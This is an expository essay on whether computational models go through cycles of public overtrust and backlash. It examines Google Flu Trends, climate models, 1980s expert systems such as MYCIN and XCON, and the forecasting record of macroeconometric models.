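# Overtrust and backlash in computational models, and what past cases suggest about AI

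## What would count as a cycle of overtrust and backlash

A computational model turns data and assumptions into an estimate, such as how many people have influenza this week or how much a bank might lose tomorrow. People must decide how much to trust that estimate before they act on it. In a familiar account, they trust a new model too readily, it fails in public, and they then trust it less than it deserves. This account is easy to give of almost any model that has had a bad year, but it is harder to show that it is true of a particular one.

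Google dropped its Flu Trends model after it failed. The model, launched in 2008, used the frequency of certain Google searches to estimate what share of doctor visits in the United States were for influenza-like illness. The official source, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collects that figure from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers and publishes it six days after each week ends, whereas Google's estimate was available almost immediately. Around the peak of the 2012–13 flu season, Google's estimate was far too high. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) describes how the public first saw the service as a poster child for big data and later as an example of its hubris. *Algorithmic futures*, an essay on the episode, dates the shutdown to 20 August 2015.

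Climate models have had a different history. Critics had attacked their accuracy for years when Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared 17 models from between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Most had predicted results "indistinguishable from what actually occurred", according to the Star Tribune's *Climate models have been pretty accurate*. So one model lost its place after it failed, while climate models were distrusted even though they performed well. These facts don't show that people ended up trusting both too little, though that may be true.

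### Reliability, trust and reliance

*Reliability* is how often a model's output is accurate enough for a stated use when checked against outcomes. *Trust* is how reliable people believe the model to be for that use. *Reliance* is using the model, paying for it, or letting it determine a decision.

The words "for a stated use" matter because whether Google Flu Trends was reliable depends on what it was used for. Kandula and Shaman compared both its estimates and the CDC's first figures, which rest on incomplete reports, with the CDC's final figures. Excluding the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were far off, its mean squared error (the average of the squared misses, which makes large misses count heavily) was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures. That made it a poor replacement for official surveillance, but it may still have been useful as a rough, early estimate for the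 week just ended, before any official figure was available. It was also useful in combination with other data. When Kandula and Shaman put Google's estimates and the official rates from the preceding weeks into a fairly simple statistical correction, the error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and ended up below that of the CDC's first figures.

Trust needs its own measure. The standard account, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In this account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Defining trust as a belief about reliability places it earlier in that sequence. A belief about how often a model is right can be compared with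 the model's actual record, which is hard to do with a feeling of confidence.

People's behaviour is a bad guide to how much they trust a system. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but don't have time to switch it on. Other people rely on a system they don't much trust because they have no alternative. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), an article on how to study people's responses to explainable AI, adds that workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance. It also notes that people may say they trust a system and then act as though they don't.

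Habit can also keep a model in use. In *Mind the hubris in mathematical modeling*, Puy and Saltelli (2022) looked at about 1,000 papers that used one of 13 global models of water, vegetation and land surface. For roughly 75% of the papers, the first author's institution was enough to predict the model used. At the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 93% of 54 papers used the same model. A model's long use is therefore weak evidence that its users have compared it with the alternatives and found it reliable. This doesn't make the models bad, and researchers may well do better work with a model they know thoroughly.

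*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems, raises a subtler measurement problem. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice, so researchers can only identify either by examining individual decisions. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is nearly always right will get good results without exercising any judgement. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of how often the person followed the system's advice will reveal this.

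The closure of Google Flu Trends in August 2015 shows a change in reliance on the model, but it doesn't show what epidemiologists believed about search data at the time. Google has given no reason for the closure, and it later gave researchers access to its search trends so that they could build their own flu models.

### Three conditions

*Overtrust* here means trust above what the evidence available at the time supported. Lee and See instead define it as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Their definition works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter has set the machine's error rate. Outside the laboratory, people deciding whether to use a model have only its record so far, and it seems unfair to fault them for not knowing what that record didn't show.

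A *trust cycle* then requires three things, in order:

1. Trust exceeded what the evidence of the time supported.
2. A visible failure or scandal followed.
3. Trust then fell below what the evidence supported.

The last condition is that trust falls below what the evidence supports. Most accounts skip it and report only that trust fell, often steeply. But a failure is evidence, and people should trust a model less after one. Suppose a bank's traders believe a model is right on 95 days in 100, when its record supports only 85. After a bad month, the record supports 75. If the traders now say 75, their trust has dropped by 20 points to match the record, which is a *warranted correction*. If they say 50, they have gone 25 points too far, which is *overcorrection*. An observer who sees only the drop can't tell which has happened. Real records are also less precise than this. If the evidence fits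 anything between 65 and 85, a belief of 70 is not an overcorrection, even if the true figure later turns out to be 80.

Hindsight can distort judgments about the first condition. In the three flu seasons before the autumn of 2012, the mean squared error of Google Flu Trends was between about 0.27 and 0.55. In 2012–13 it was 5.85. A health official who expected errors of the usual size in October 2012 was relying on three seasons of experience, and the larger errors that followed don't make that expectation overtrust. An official who had stopped looking at the CDC's figures because Google's were available had less justification, since the CDC's first figures were public and had been closer than Google's to the final figures in each of those three seasons.

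Hindsight can also make past distrust of a model look less reasonable than it was, though people notice this less. Hausfather's comparison now supports trust in the older climate models, but a sceptic in 1985 could not have consulted it, because most of the warming it measured them against had not happened yet. To show that such a sceptic trusted the models too little, one has to establish what the physics and observations of 1985 already supported.

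Overtrust can be identified without hindsight. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was a best-seller about a computer model of the whole world, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built using the methods of the computer pioneer Jay Forrester. It predicted that industrial society would collapse around 2050. *The World in a Machine* (Edwards, 2000) reports that the data were generally poor and in many cases guesses, and that the modellers had adjusted the parameters until runs starting in 1900 roughly matched the historical trends. A careful reader in 1972 could have seen that a fit produced this way is weak evidence that the model can predict the future.

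The same book fits the rest of the pattern poorly. It sold over seven million copies, and within a couple of years most scientists regarded its models with indifference or contempt. But nothing had failed, since the predicted collapse was more than seventy years away, and the scientists who scorned the models were probably not the people who had believed in them. The Club of Rome, which had commissioned the work, went on convening presidents and prime ministers through the 1970s. When two groups disagree about a model throughout, the result can look like a cycle even if nobody's trust rises or falls, so the three conditions have to hold for the same people and the same use.

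A scandal can also pass without a lasting loss of public trust. In 2009 a hacker took more than 1,000 emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics used them to accuse the scientists of misconduct. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* summarises surveys in which 72% of Americans had at least moderate trust in what environmental scientists said in 2006, and 74% did in 2020. Surveys fourteen years apart could miss a short dip, and the question was about scientists, not their models. Still, these figures are evidence against a lasting public backlash.

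Google Flu Trends failed visibly, but it is less clear that it meets the third condition, that the backlash went too far. Kandula and Shaman think it did, and call the service's bad reputation "probably misplaced". Their view has some support, because researchers had reported before the shutdown that combining the search estimates with slightly older official data reduced the errors. But their own table shows that the uncorrected estimates were less accurate than the CDC's first figures in every season, including the last one, after Google had revised the model again, so people were right to stop believing them. Any overcorrection lay in giving up on search data as an input, and there is less evidence for that than the case's reputation suggests.

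### Four candidate cases

Four kinds of model often come up as examples of the cycle. One is the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules drawn from human specialists to recommend, for example, a diagnosis or the list of parts for a customer's order. Many companies adopted expert systems in the 1980s, but enthusiasm for them had faded by the early 1990s.

Macroeconometric models, in use since the 1960s, are systems of equations that describe a whole economy. Economists estimate the coefficients from past data and use the models to forecast output, prices and employment. The models came under attack in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together.

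Banks adopted Value at Risk, or VaR, in the 1990s. It is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, specified share of days, such as 1%. In the financial crisis of 2007–2008, some large banks' losses exceeded their VaR far more often than that, and many commentators blamed the models.

Climate models grew out of the computerised weather forecasts of the 1950s. They divide the atmosphere into boxes and compute, step by step, how conditions in each box change. By the 1960s modellers were using them to estimate the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Edwards reports that most of their estimates were between 1 and 6°C of warming.

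### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all three conditions, because the test compares a belief with a record, and few sources contain both.

Histories are best at establishing the order of events and what people could have known at each point. They are weaker on how many people held a given belief. Edwards's claim that most scientists came to despise the world models is a historian's judgement based on what the vocal ones published, and the views of the silent ones are hard to recover. Follow-ups of deployed systems, in which a researcher checks years later which ones are still running, provide a count instead of an impression. They measure reliance, though, and a company may have abandoned a program because it gave bad advice or because the one employee who maintained it left.

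A *backtest* compares a model's past predictions with what happened, so it measures the model's reliability but not what people believed about it. How much a backtest shows depends on the figures used for comparison and on whether the model's builders had already seen the outcomes. Kandula and Shaman's main criticism of earlier studies of Google Flu Trends is that most compared it with the final official figures and overlooked the errors in the figures that health departments had at the time. The 1972 world model matched the twentieth century up to that point because the modellers had adjusted its parameters to produce the match. Only an *out-of-sample test*, on data that played no part in building the model, would have counted in its favour.

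Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly what they believe. But a survey can show a fall in trust only if comparable people were asked the same question before and after the failure. The question must also specify what is being trusted, because trust in scientists, in a model's forecasts and in the policies that people attach to those forecasts can change independently.

Of these methods, only experiments can isolate the effect of a failure. The experimenter shows a model's mistakes to a randomly chosen group of participants but not to the rest, then sees who still uses it. Because the experimenter also knows how good the model is, they can calculate overcorrection. But experiments are artificial. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and a novice with a small payment at stake may not behave like a central banker who has used the same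 model for a decade.

Before-and-after comparisons examine what happened when an institution changed its rules, for instance by starting to publish its forecast errors. They use real decisions by professionals. But institutions tend to change their rules after a crisis, when much else is also changing, so it helps to compare the institution with a similar one that kept its rules.

These cases are a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody thought worth studying. Imagine 100 models that each suffer a serious failure. In 10 of them, trust collapses to well below what the record supports, and in the other 90, users complain, adjust and keep using the model. Writers will cover the 10, and a reader who knows only those will find the cycle in every case, when the true rate is one in ten. The same concern applies to broader versions of the story, such as the "hype cycle" that the consultancy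 Gartner draws for new technologies.

Computerised weather forecasting is the sort of case this list misses, because its history is dull and people seldom bring it up when they discuss trust in models. Sweden began routine national forecasts by computer in 1954 and the United States in 1955. The early models were crude, and Edwards describes how human forecasters combined the computer's maps with radar and their own knowledge of local conditions while the models slowly improved. Expert systems, macroeconometric models, VaR and climate models are on the list because people already say they fit the pattern. These cases can show whether the cycle happens and what it looks like, but estimating how often it happens would require a list of models drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

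## Follow-ups of deployed systems: expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s

A 1987 catalogue recorded commercial expert systems near the height of enthusiasm for them. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced an important subset of those systems and found that about a third were still thriving in 1992. Companies had stopped using most of the others, in many cases for reasons that had little to do with how well the systems performed. This fits badly with the usual story that businesses adopted expert systems enthusiastically, then dropped them because they didn't work.

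### Rules and chains of inference

An expert system stores its knowledge as a list of if-then rules, separate from the program that uses them. That program, the *inference engine*, works out which rules apply to a given case. Knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When an answer was wrong, they traced the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change.

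Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give a near-English version of one such rule from XCON (originally called R1), the program Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out how the parts of a customer's computer should fit together. The rule applies when the current task is to put modules of a certain type into a backplane (the board they plug into), the program has already picked the module to try, and some further conditions hold. It then sets the next task, which is to check the panel space for a multiplexer. Each step changes the facts on record, which makes another rule applicable, and so on until the configuration is complete.

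MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, worked in the opposite direction, from a question back to the facts needed to answer it. To choose drugs for a patient with meningitis, for example, it first has to establish which organisms might be responsible. One rule, simplified here, raises the estimated likelihood of tuberculosis if the patient had headaches and other neurological symptoms for at least a week before coming to hospital. That fact is missing, so the program prompts the doctor for it. If the doctor types "nine days", the rule applies, the program adds tuberculosis to the list of organisms to treat, and another rule adds drugs that act against it.

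Most of MYCIN's chains of inference were short. As Bobrow and colleagues point out, the program had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. Rules in such systems also often left out the limits of the specialist's knowledge, so a program could apply them to a case they didn't fit and give no sign of a problem.

### MYCIN's trial and its missing users

Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received were a tenth set. Eight specialists from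 other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
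| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored higher than all nine human prescribers, but it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. A cautious conclusion is that it performed like a good specialist on this task. Its 65% score means little without the human scores, because the evaluators often disagreed. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug too and marked MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. Someone who knew only the 65% might have concluded that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time and trusted it less than the trial warranted.

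Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its builders explain that they didn't try to introduce it, because they expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes or even an hour. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, funding to extend the rules was hard to find, and the builders wanted to work on other problems. They stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its rules outdated.

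Hardly anyone relied on MYCIN, although its measured reliability was high and nobody had lost faith in it. Its builders designed their next program, ONCOCIN, around the routine of a cancer clinic. It replaced a form that doctors would otherwise have filled in by hand, took five to seven minutes at the terminal, and went into limited use in 1981.

### XCON and the boom

DEC's customers could choose from a wide range of components, and some of their orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that wouldn't work together. Technical editors had to check the orders by hand, which held up production. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, Polit recalls that many attempts to automate the job had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University and several colleagues built XCON. They delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules.

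According to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC almost cancelled XCON three times. The term "expert system" had raised very high hopes, and the prototype kept making mistakes. Cancelling it might have been defensible on the evidence available in 1980. DEC instead set up a group that sorted the reported problems by cause and made a specific person responsible for fixing each kind. By 1986, XCON had about 3,500 rules and was configuring over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 computers.

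DEC put the savings from XCON and a related system at more than $40 million a year. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, gives a lower figure, $25 million, for XCON. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems described how XCON had shortened delivery times by months.

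Researchers founded companies to sell tools and services for building expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor whose group had developed MYCIN, co-founded three. Two companies that came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the language used in most AI research. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could communicate with in ordinary language, and Feigenbaum warned that the United States would lose its lead in computing unless it spent heavily on expert systems. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency promised Congress direct military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case, and assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. *Implications for AI Research*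 (Senator, 2026) compares this boom with the current one in language models and puts typical estimates of investment in expert systems at around $1 billion for 1985 alone.

### The 1984 panel

Some people in the field thought expectations had run too far ahead. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion on the subject at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 conference. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened by describing a worst case in which, within five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its vehicles wouldn't drive, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid any connection with AI. McDermott said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", but considered even a milder version unlikely.

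The panel disagreed about how disappointed customers would behave. Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about large companies that had staffed their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that when those groups produced little, the companies' presidents would complain to senior defence officials, and research funding would disappear even if AI was capable of more. John McDermott, XCON's designer, doubted this. He thought people who expected too much would become better informed and keep paying as long as a reasonable share of projects proved useful. In effect, Schank expected an overcorrection, while John McDermott expected a warranted correction. Ron Ohlander of DARPA forecast a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would hold up and probably grow.

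A question from the audience is better evidence of overtrust than any of these forecasts. The questioner asked for examples of expert systems that were successful in operation, other than XCON, and added, "I don't see any." John McDermott named several but admitted he did not know how their owners used them or how much money they saved. DEC had four or five others in use, mostly newer and less widely used than XCON. A careful investor in 1984 could therefore have learned that the public case for the new industry depended heavily on XCON, a single program at DEC.

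Later surveys suggest that published reports of working expert systems remained scarce for some years. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, but 97% of the papers had appeared since 1986, after much of the investment. The Computer Museum told visitors in a 1985–86 exhibit text that industry was already using several hundred. Yet Mingers and Adlam (1989) found few reports when they searched the literature for expert systems in actual use. In a British survey, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins judged the working systems "relatively simple in form and scope".

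Published reports probably missed some successes, since a company has little reason to tell its competitors about a program that makes money. Software Memories' *AI memories*, the recollections of someone who dealt with AI vendors in the 1980s, describes a 1984 conference talk in which a man from United Airlines said that a flight-pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The author assumed that he had misspoken, and United didn't let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time. If the figure was right, one of the most valuable expert systems of the decade did nothing to improve the technology's reputation.

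### The bust

The companies that sold the tools suffered first. Lisp workstations lost their market to much cheaper general-purpose machines from firms such as Sun, which had many more customers. Senator explains that general tools for writing rules were also a poor business, because the main expense was collecting a specialist's knowledge, and customers wanted products that already contained it.

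By contrast, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an annual review in a trade newsletter, describes user companies that had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years, while several vendors closed. It estimates that several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were working. Sales of medium-priced tools rose by more than a quarter, from about 3,500 in 1988 to 4,500 in 1989, but this was still a disappointment because the newsletter had forecast 7,000. Revenue from mainframe tools doubled to about $22 million. These are rough estimates, based partly on what vendors chose to disclose. A newsletter about expert systems also had an interest in their future, though it did report its own failed forecasts.

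DARPA's retreat came closer to Drew McDermott's worst case. The agency abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leaders later shifted computing research towards high-performance numerical machines. According to Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM, budget cuts contributed to the change, and the initiative's work on speech recognition had gone well. A lower opinion of AI was therefore not the only reason for the shift.

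Companies that had bought the tools also found that keeping the rules up to date was expensive. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and DEC's engineers had needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, less than half of the lower estimate of XCON's savings. DEC could afford that, but Haigh argues that few other companies could, particularly when a shortage of specialists had pushed up their wages.

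### Gill's follow-up

Gill accepted that vendors had failed, large companies had cut back, and a market forecast at $4 billion had turned out an order of magnitude smaller. To find out what had happened to the systems themselves, Gill took commercial applications from the 1987 catalogue, located an important subset of them through a telephone survey, and gathered detailed information on each one. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive. If the rate was steady, roughly a fifth of the remaining systems were lost each year.

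Gill then used statistical and qualitative analysis to look for the causes. The most important factors appeared to be managerial. Users hadn't accepted the system, the company couldn't keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. For many of the short-lived systems, failure to meet technical or economic goals was not the problem.

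The study avoids the bias of looking only at famous failures, because the catalogue came before the outcomes. But projects that never worked were unlikely to enter a catalogue of commercial applications, so Gill's systems were probably better than the average attempt. The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary business software of the same age, which companies replace and abandon too. Without knowing how much of that software survived from 1987 to 1992, nobody can say whether a survival rate of one in three was unusually low.

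The causes are also open to interpretation. "Lack of acceptance by users" could describe people who found a system slow and awkward, as MYCIN's builders feared doctors would, or people who had seen it give bad advice. In the second case, users might have been right to distrust the system.

### Were the systems too brittle?

Senator takes a harsher view of the technology. Expert systems were brittle, meaning that their results became unreliable near or beyond the limits of what their rules covered. They lacked common sense, couldn't learn, handled incomplete information badly, and cost a lot to build and maintain. Even a system that worked might save little. A diagnostic system, for instance, would help with only a small part of a doctor's job. On this view, people stopped trusting expert systems because they had come to understand these weaknesses.

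A first-hand account supports this. In a comment on the Software Memories post, a former DEC employee who had helped bring XCON into the company recalls that when its developers added rules, the program would often fall into an endless loop, and finding the cause took hours. The developers eventually added a kind of clock that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, which defeated much of the purpose of letting the engine choose among them. In the mid-1990s, the same person saw rule-based programs for diagnosing network faults give absurd answers to problems slightly outside their rules. This person was working for a competitor by then, but the description matches what Bobrow and colleagues wrote in 1986 about rules without stated limits.

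Gill and Senator are partly describing different stages. Brittleness would have ended many projects before they could be catalogued, whereas Gill studied systems that had been. Maintenance belongs in both accounts. When half of a program's rules change every year and their interactions are hard to trace, losing one developer can end its use. Gill classes that loss as a management problem, but a program that was easier to change would have survived it. The technical critics are therefore right about upkeep, even if most of the catalogued systems gave good enough advice.

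### One AI winter or two

People often describe the bust as AI's second. In that account, the first winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for a British research council in 1973. Senator's history includes this earlier winter. If it happened, AI has been through the same cycle at least twice, which makes the cycle look like a property of the field.

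In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes that AI collapsed in the 1970s. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The term "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books during the 1970s. Lighthill's report was commissioned to justify withdrawing funds from one laboratory in Edinburgh, and Haigh doubts that it set off an international collapse. Meanwhile, a law that Congress passed in 1973 had barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use, regardless of what anyone thought of AI.

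Membership figures measure interest, which can rise while sponsors lose confidence. Haigh accepts that a few leading laboratories, whose members later wrote much of the history, may have suffered. But the evidence for a general backlash in the 1970s is weak, so expert systems are better treated as a separate case than as a repeat of an earlier one.

The same kinds of evidence support the opposite conclusion about the later AI winter. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. Research grants became harder to get, and start-ups could no longer find investors.

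### Where the rules went

Drew McDermott's worst case included researchers changing the names of their projects, and companies did something similar. In the 1980s, people used the term "expert system" for almost any program that automated a complex process with encoded rules. Haigh writes that in the 1990s the same basic idea returned as "business logic", and rule-based automation became central to network security. Senator adds that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. An expert system that had to work alongside a company's records was more useful as part of the database than on a separate machine.

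A count of programs sold as expert systems would therefore exaggerate the fall in reliance on hand-written rules. Some firms may have held back too much. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found very little use of the available technology, mostly in routine roles. The 12 managers interviewed worried that their country's firms might lose a competitive advantage. But low use is evidence of overcorrection only if the unused systems would have repaid their cost, which maintenance made doubtful for many companies.

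### A verdict on the three conditions

Investors, vendors and DARPA's planners meet the first condition. In 1984 they could have checked how many systems were in profitable use, and according to public information, very few were. The second condition also holds, although the visible failures were mainly bankruptcies, missed sales forecasts and a cancelled vehicle, and rarely systems that had given disastrous advice.

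The third condition, overcorrection, is unproven. The evidence suggests that companies using expert systems either lost trust in them for good reason or did not generally lose trust. A trade newsletter found these companies gaining confidence while their suppliers went out of business. Investors had good reason to leave a market a tenth of the expected size. Overcorrection is most plausible in the funding of AI research, where the poor reputation of one method made it harder to get money for others. Falling grants and conference attendance don't prove it, because they don't show that funders around 1990 rated those other methods lower than their results at the time justified.

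## Archives and forecast contests: macroeconometric models since the 1960s

Few people kept figures on how often expert systems were right. Macroeconometric models left a far better record, because a forecast of next year's output can be checked against the official figure soon after the year ends. Some of the modellers' letters also survive, so historians can compare how well the models performed with what the modellers believed about them.

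### Building and adjusting the Fed-MIT-Penn model

All the equations in a macroeconometric model must hold at the same time. In a toy economy, households might spend $20 billion plus 60% of national income, while firms and the government together spend $100 billion. Income equals total spending, so the only solution is an income of $300 billion, with households spending $200 billion. If the government spends another $10 billion, income rises to $325 billion. A modeller would estimate the 60% from past data, but the $100 billion comes from outside the model, so a forecaster has to guess its future value. In a working model, many equations also depend on the previous quarter's values. Modellers solve for one quarter, feed the answers into the next, and continue as far ahead as they like.

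Between 1966 and 1970, the Federal Reserve Board (the Fed, the US central bank), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Pennsylvania built one of the main macroeconometric models. Backhouse and Cherrier (2019) recount in *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* that the partners wanted different things from it. The Fed's economists, led by Frank de Leeuw and Edward Gramlich, needed forecasts and a way to trace how the bank's decisions affected spending. Franco Modigliani of MIT and Albert Ando of Pennsylvania hoped to settle an argument with Milton Friedman, who held that the money supply explained output better than Keynesian theories of spending did.

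Graduate students wrote many of the pieces. Each took a topic such as housing or wages, worked on it for months and sent back a block of equations. A block could fit its own data well and still give absurd results when combined with the others. To check for this, the team ran the whole model for up to 38 quarters, feeding its own predictions back into it. The predictions often went wildly off course, and the modellers regarded eight years without this happening as a major achievement. De Leeuw found that the errors shrank if consumption no longer depended on current income. Modigliani objected, because there was a good theoretical reason for including current income. The two groups kept separate versions until 1969, and the Fed kept changes to its own version confidential, partly because it feared embarrassment if strange early results became public.

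Forecasters also adjusted finished models by hand. Suppose households in the toy economy have spent $4 billion more than their equation predicted for several quarters in a row. The forecaster can raise the equation's intercept from $20 billion to $24 billion, which raises predicted income to $310 billion. Economists call this an *add factor*, an intercept adjustment or, pejoratively, fudging. The adjustment can account for anything the forecaster knows that the equations leave out, such as an approaching strike.

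Businesses paid well for forecasts that included such judgements. McGraw-Hill bought one forecasting company, Data Resources, for over $100 million in 1979. Arnold Kling, a former Fed economist, thought most customers valued the judgement of people like Otto Eckstein, its founder, more than the models. The econometrician Ray Fair found support for this in earlier analyses of two large models. Forecasts that used add factors (forecasters' adjustments to the equations) and guesses about tax rates and other outside figures had been more accurate than the unadjusted equations with the true figures.

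Neither the people closest to the Fed-MIT-Penn model nor the Fed's chairmen seem to have overtrusted it. Those closest to it had modest expectations of its forecasts. Ando told a research council that he was not optimistic about the short-run forecasts, and Gramlich admitted that they "left something to be desired". Lyle Gramley, a senior Fed economist who supported the project, didn't trust its forecasts either. William McChesney Martin, the Fed's chairman until 1970, and his successor, Arthur Burns, were both very sceptical of such models. Several colleagues recalled that the staff had to prepare three policy scenarios for each meeting, and that Burns wanted the middle one to describe the policy he already preferred.

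### Contests with simple extrapolation

Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, asked whether seven models could forecast better than an *autoregression*, a formula that contains no economics and predicts a variable from its own recent values. One such equation predicts real gross national product (GNP), the total output of a country's residents adjusted for inflation. It multiplies the latest quarter's GNP by 1.443, subtracts 0.4413 times the previous quarter's, and adds 1.68. If GNP was $495 billion in one quarter and $500 billion in the next, the equation predicts about $505 billion for the quarter after that.

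To make the contest fair, Cooper re-estimated all seven models on the same data, from 1949 to 1960, and used them to forecast each quarter from 1961 to 1965. Each forecast was for one quarter ahead and used the true figures for the previous quarters, along with the true values of variables determined outside the model. The table gives each model's mean squared error divided by that of the autoregression, so a number below 1 means the model was more accurate.

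| Variable, one quarter ahead | Most accurate model | Least accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | 0.41 | 47 |
| GNP in current dollars | 2.0 | 27 |
| Real imports | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| Real inventory investment | 0.66 | 7.3 |
| GNP price index | 0.83 | about 440 |
| Total employment | 6.7 | 18 |
| Number of unemployed | 35 | about 1,700 |

The autoregressions came first on 18 of the 33 lines in Cooper's summary of the forecast period. Even this count favors the models, because on each line the autoregression had to beat the best of up to seven models, and a forecaster in 1961 could not have known which model that would be. Cooper concluded that the models were not, in general, better than mechanical forecasting. About twenty years earlier, the economist Carl Christ had reached much the same conclusion about earlier models.

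The Fed-MIT-Penn model appeared too late for Cooper's study, but Nelson (1972) examined it in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*. Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, calls Nelson's paper a classic and places it in a series of papers from the early 1970s in which simple extrapolations often forecast as well as the large models.

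Modellers attacked Cooper's method in comments printed with the study. Stephen Goldfeld, who had built one of the seven models, complained that Cooper had changed some of them substantially. One was designed to predict half-yearly changes, and Cooper converted it to predict quarterly levels. Others originally excluded the Korean War, which Cooper's data included. A ratio of 1,700 suggests that something went wrong in the refitting. Goldfeld also reported better results for the Fed-MIT-Penn model. Its mean squared error for real GNP one quarter ahead was 12.2 between 1958 and 1968, against about 21 for an autoregression over a similar period. But the modellers had probably used data from most of those years to build it.

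The critics' other main complaint was about the forecast horizon. Real GNP changes little in three months, so its latest value already contains most of the information a forecaster needs. Over longer periods, an autoregression has to use its own earlier forecasts as inputs, including their errors. Three economists at the Commerce Department's Office of Business Economics compared an autoregression with a later version of their own model. At one quarter ahead, the model's average error in real GNP was $3.09 billion and the autoregression's was $3.60 billion, a ratio of 0.86. At six quarters, the errors were $5.98 billion and $14.43 billion, a ratio of 0.41.

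Cooper replied that these figures came from the years used to fit the model. In a test on new data from 1961 and 1962, the autoregression forecast better. One model's mean squared error for real GNP was 1.9 times the autoregression's at one quarter ahead, and 4.5 times when the forecasts continued without correction. Cooper acknowledged that the test covered only one model over two years. But in 1972 nobody in this exchange had produced good out-of-sample evidence that the equations alone could forecast better than extrapolation, even at long horizons.

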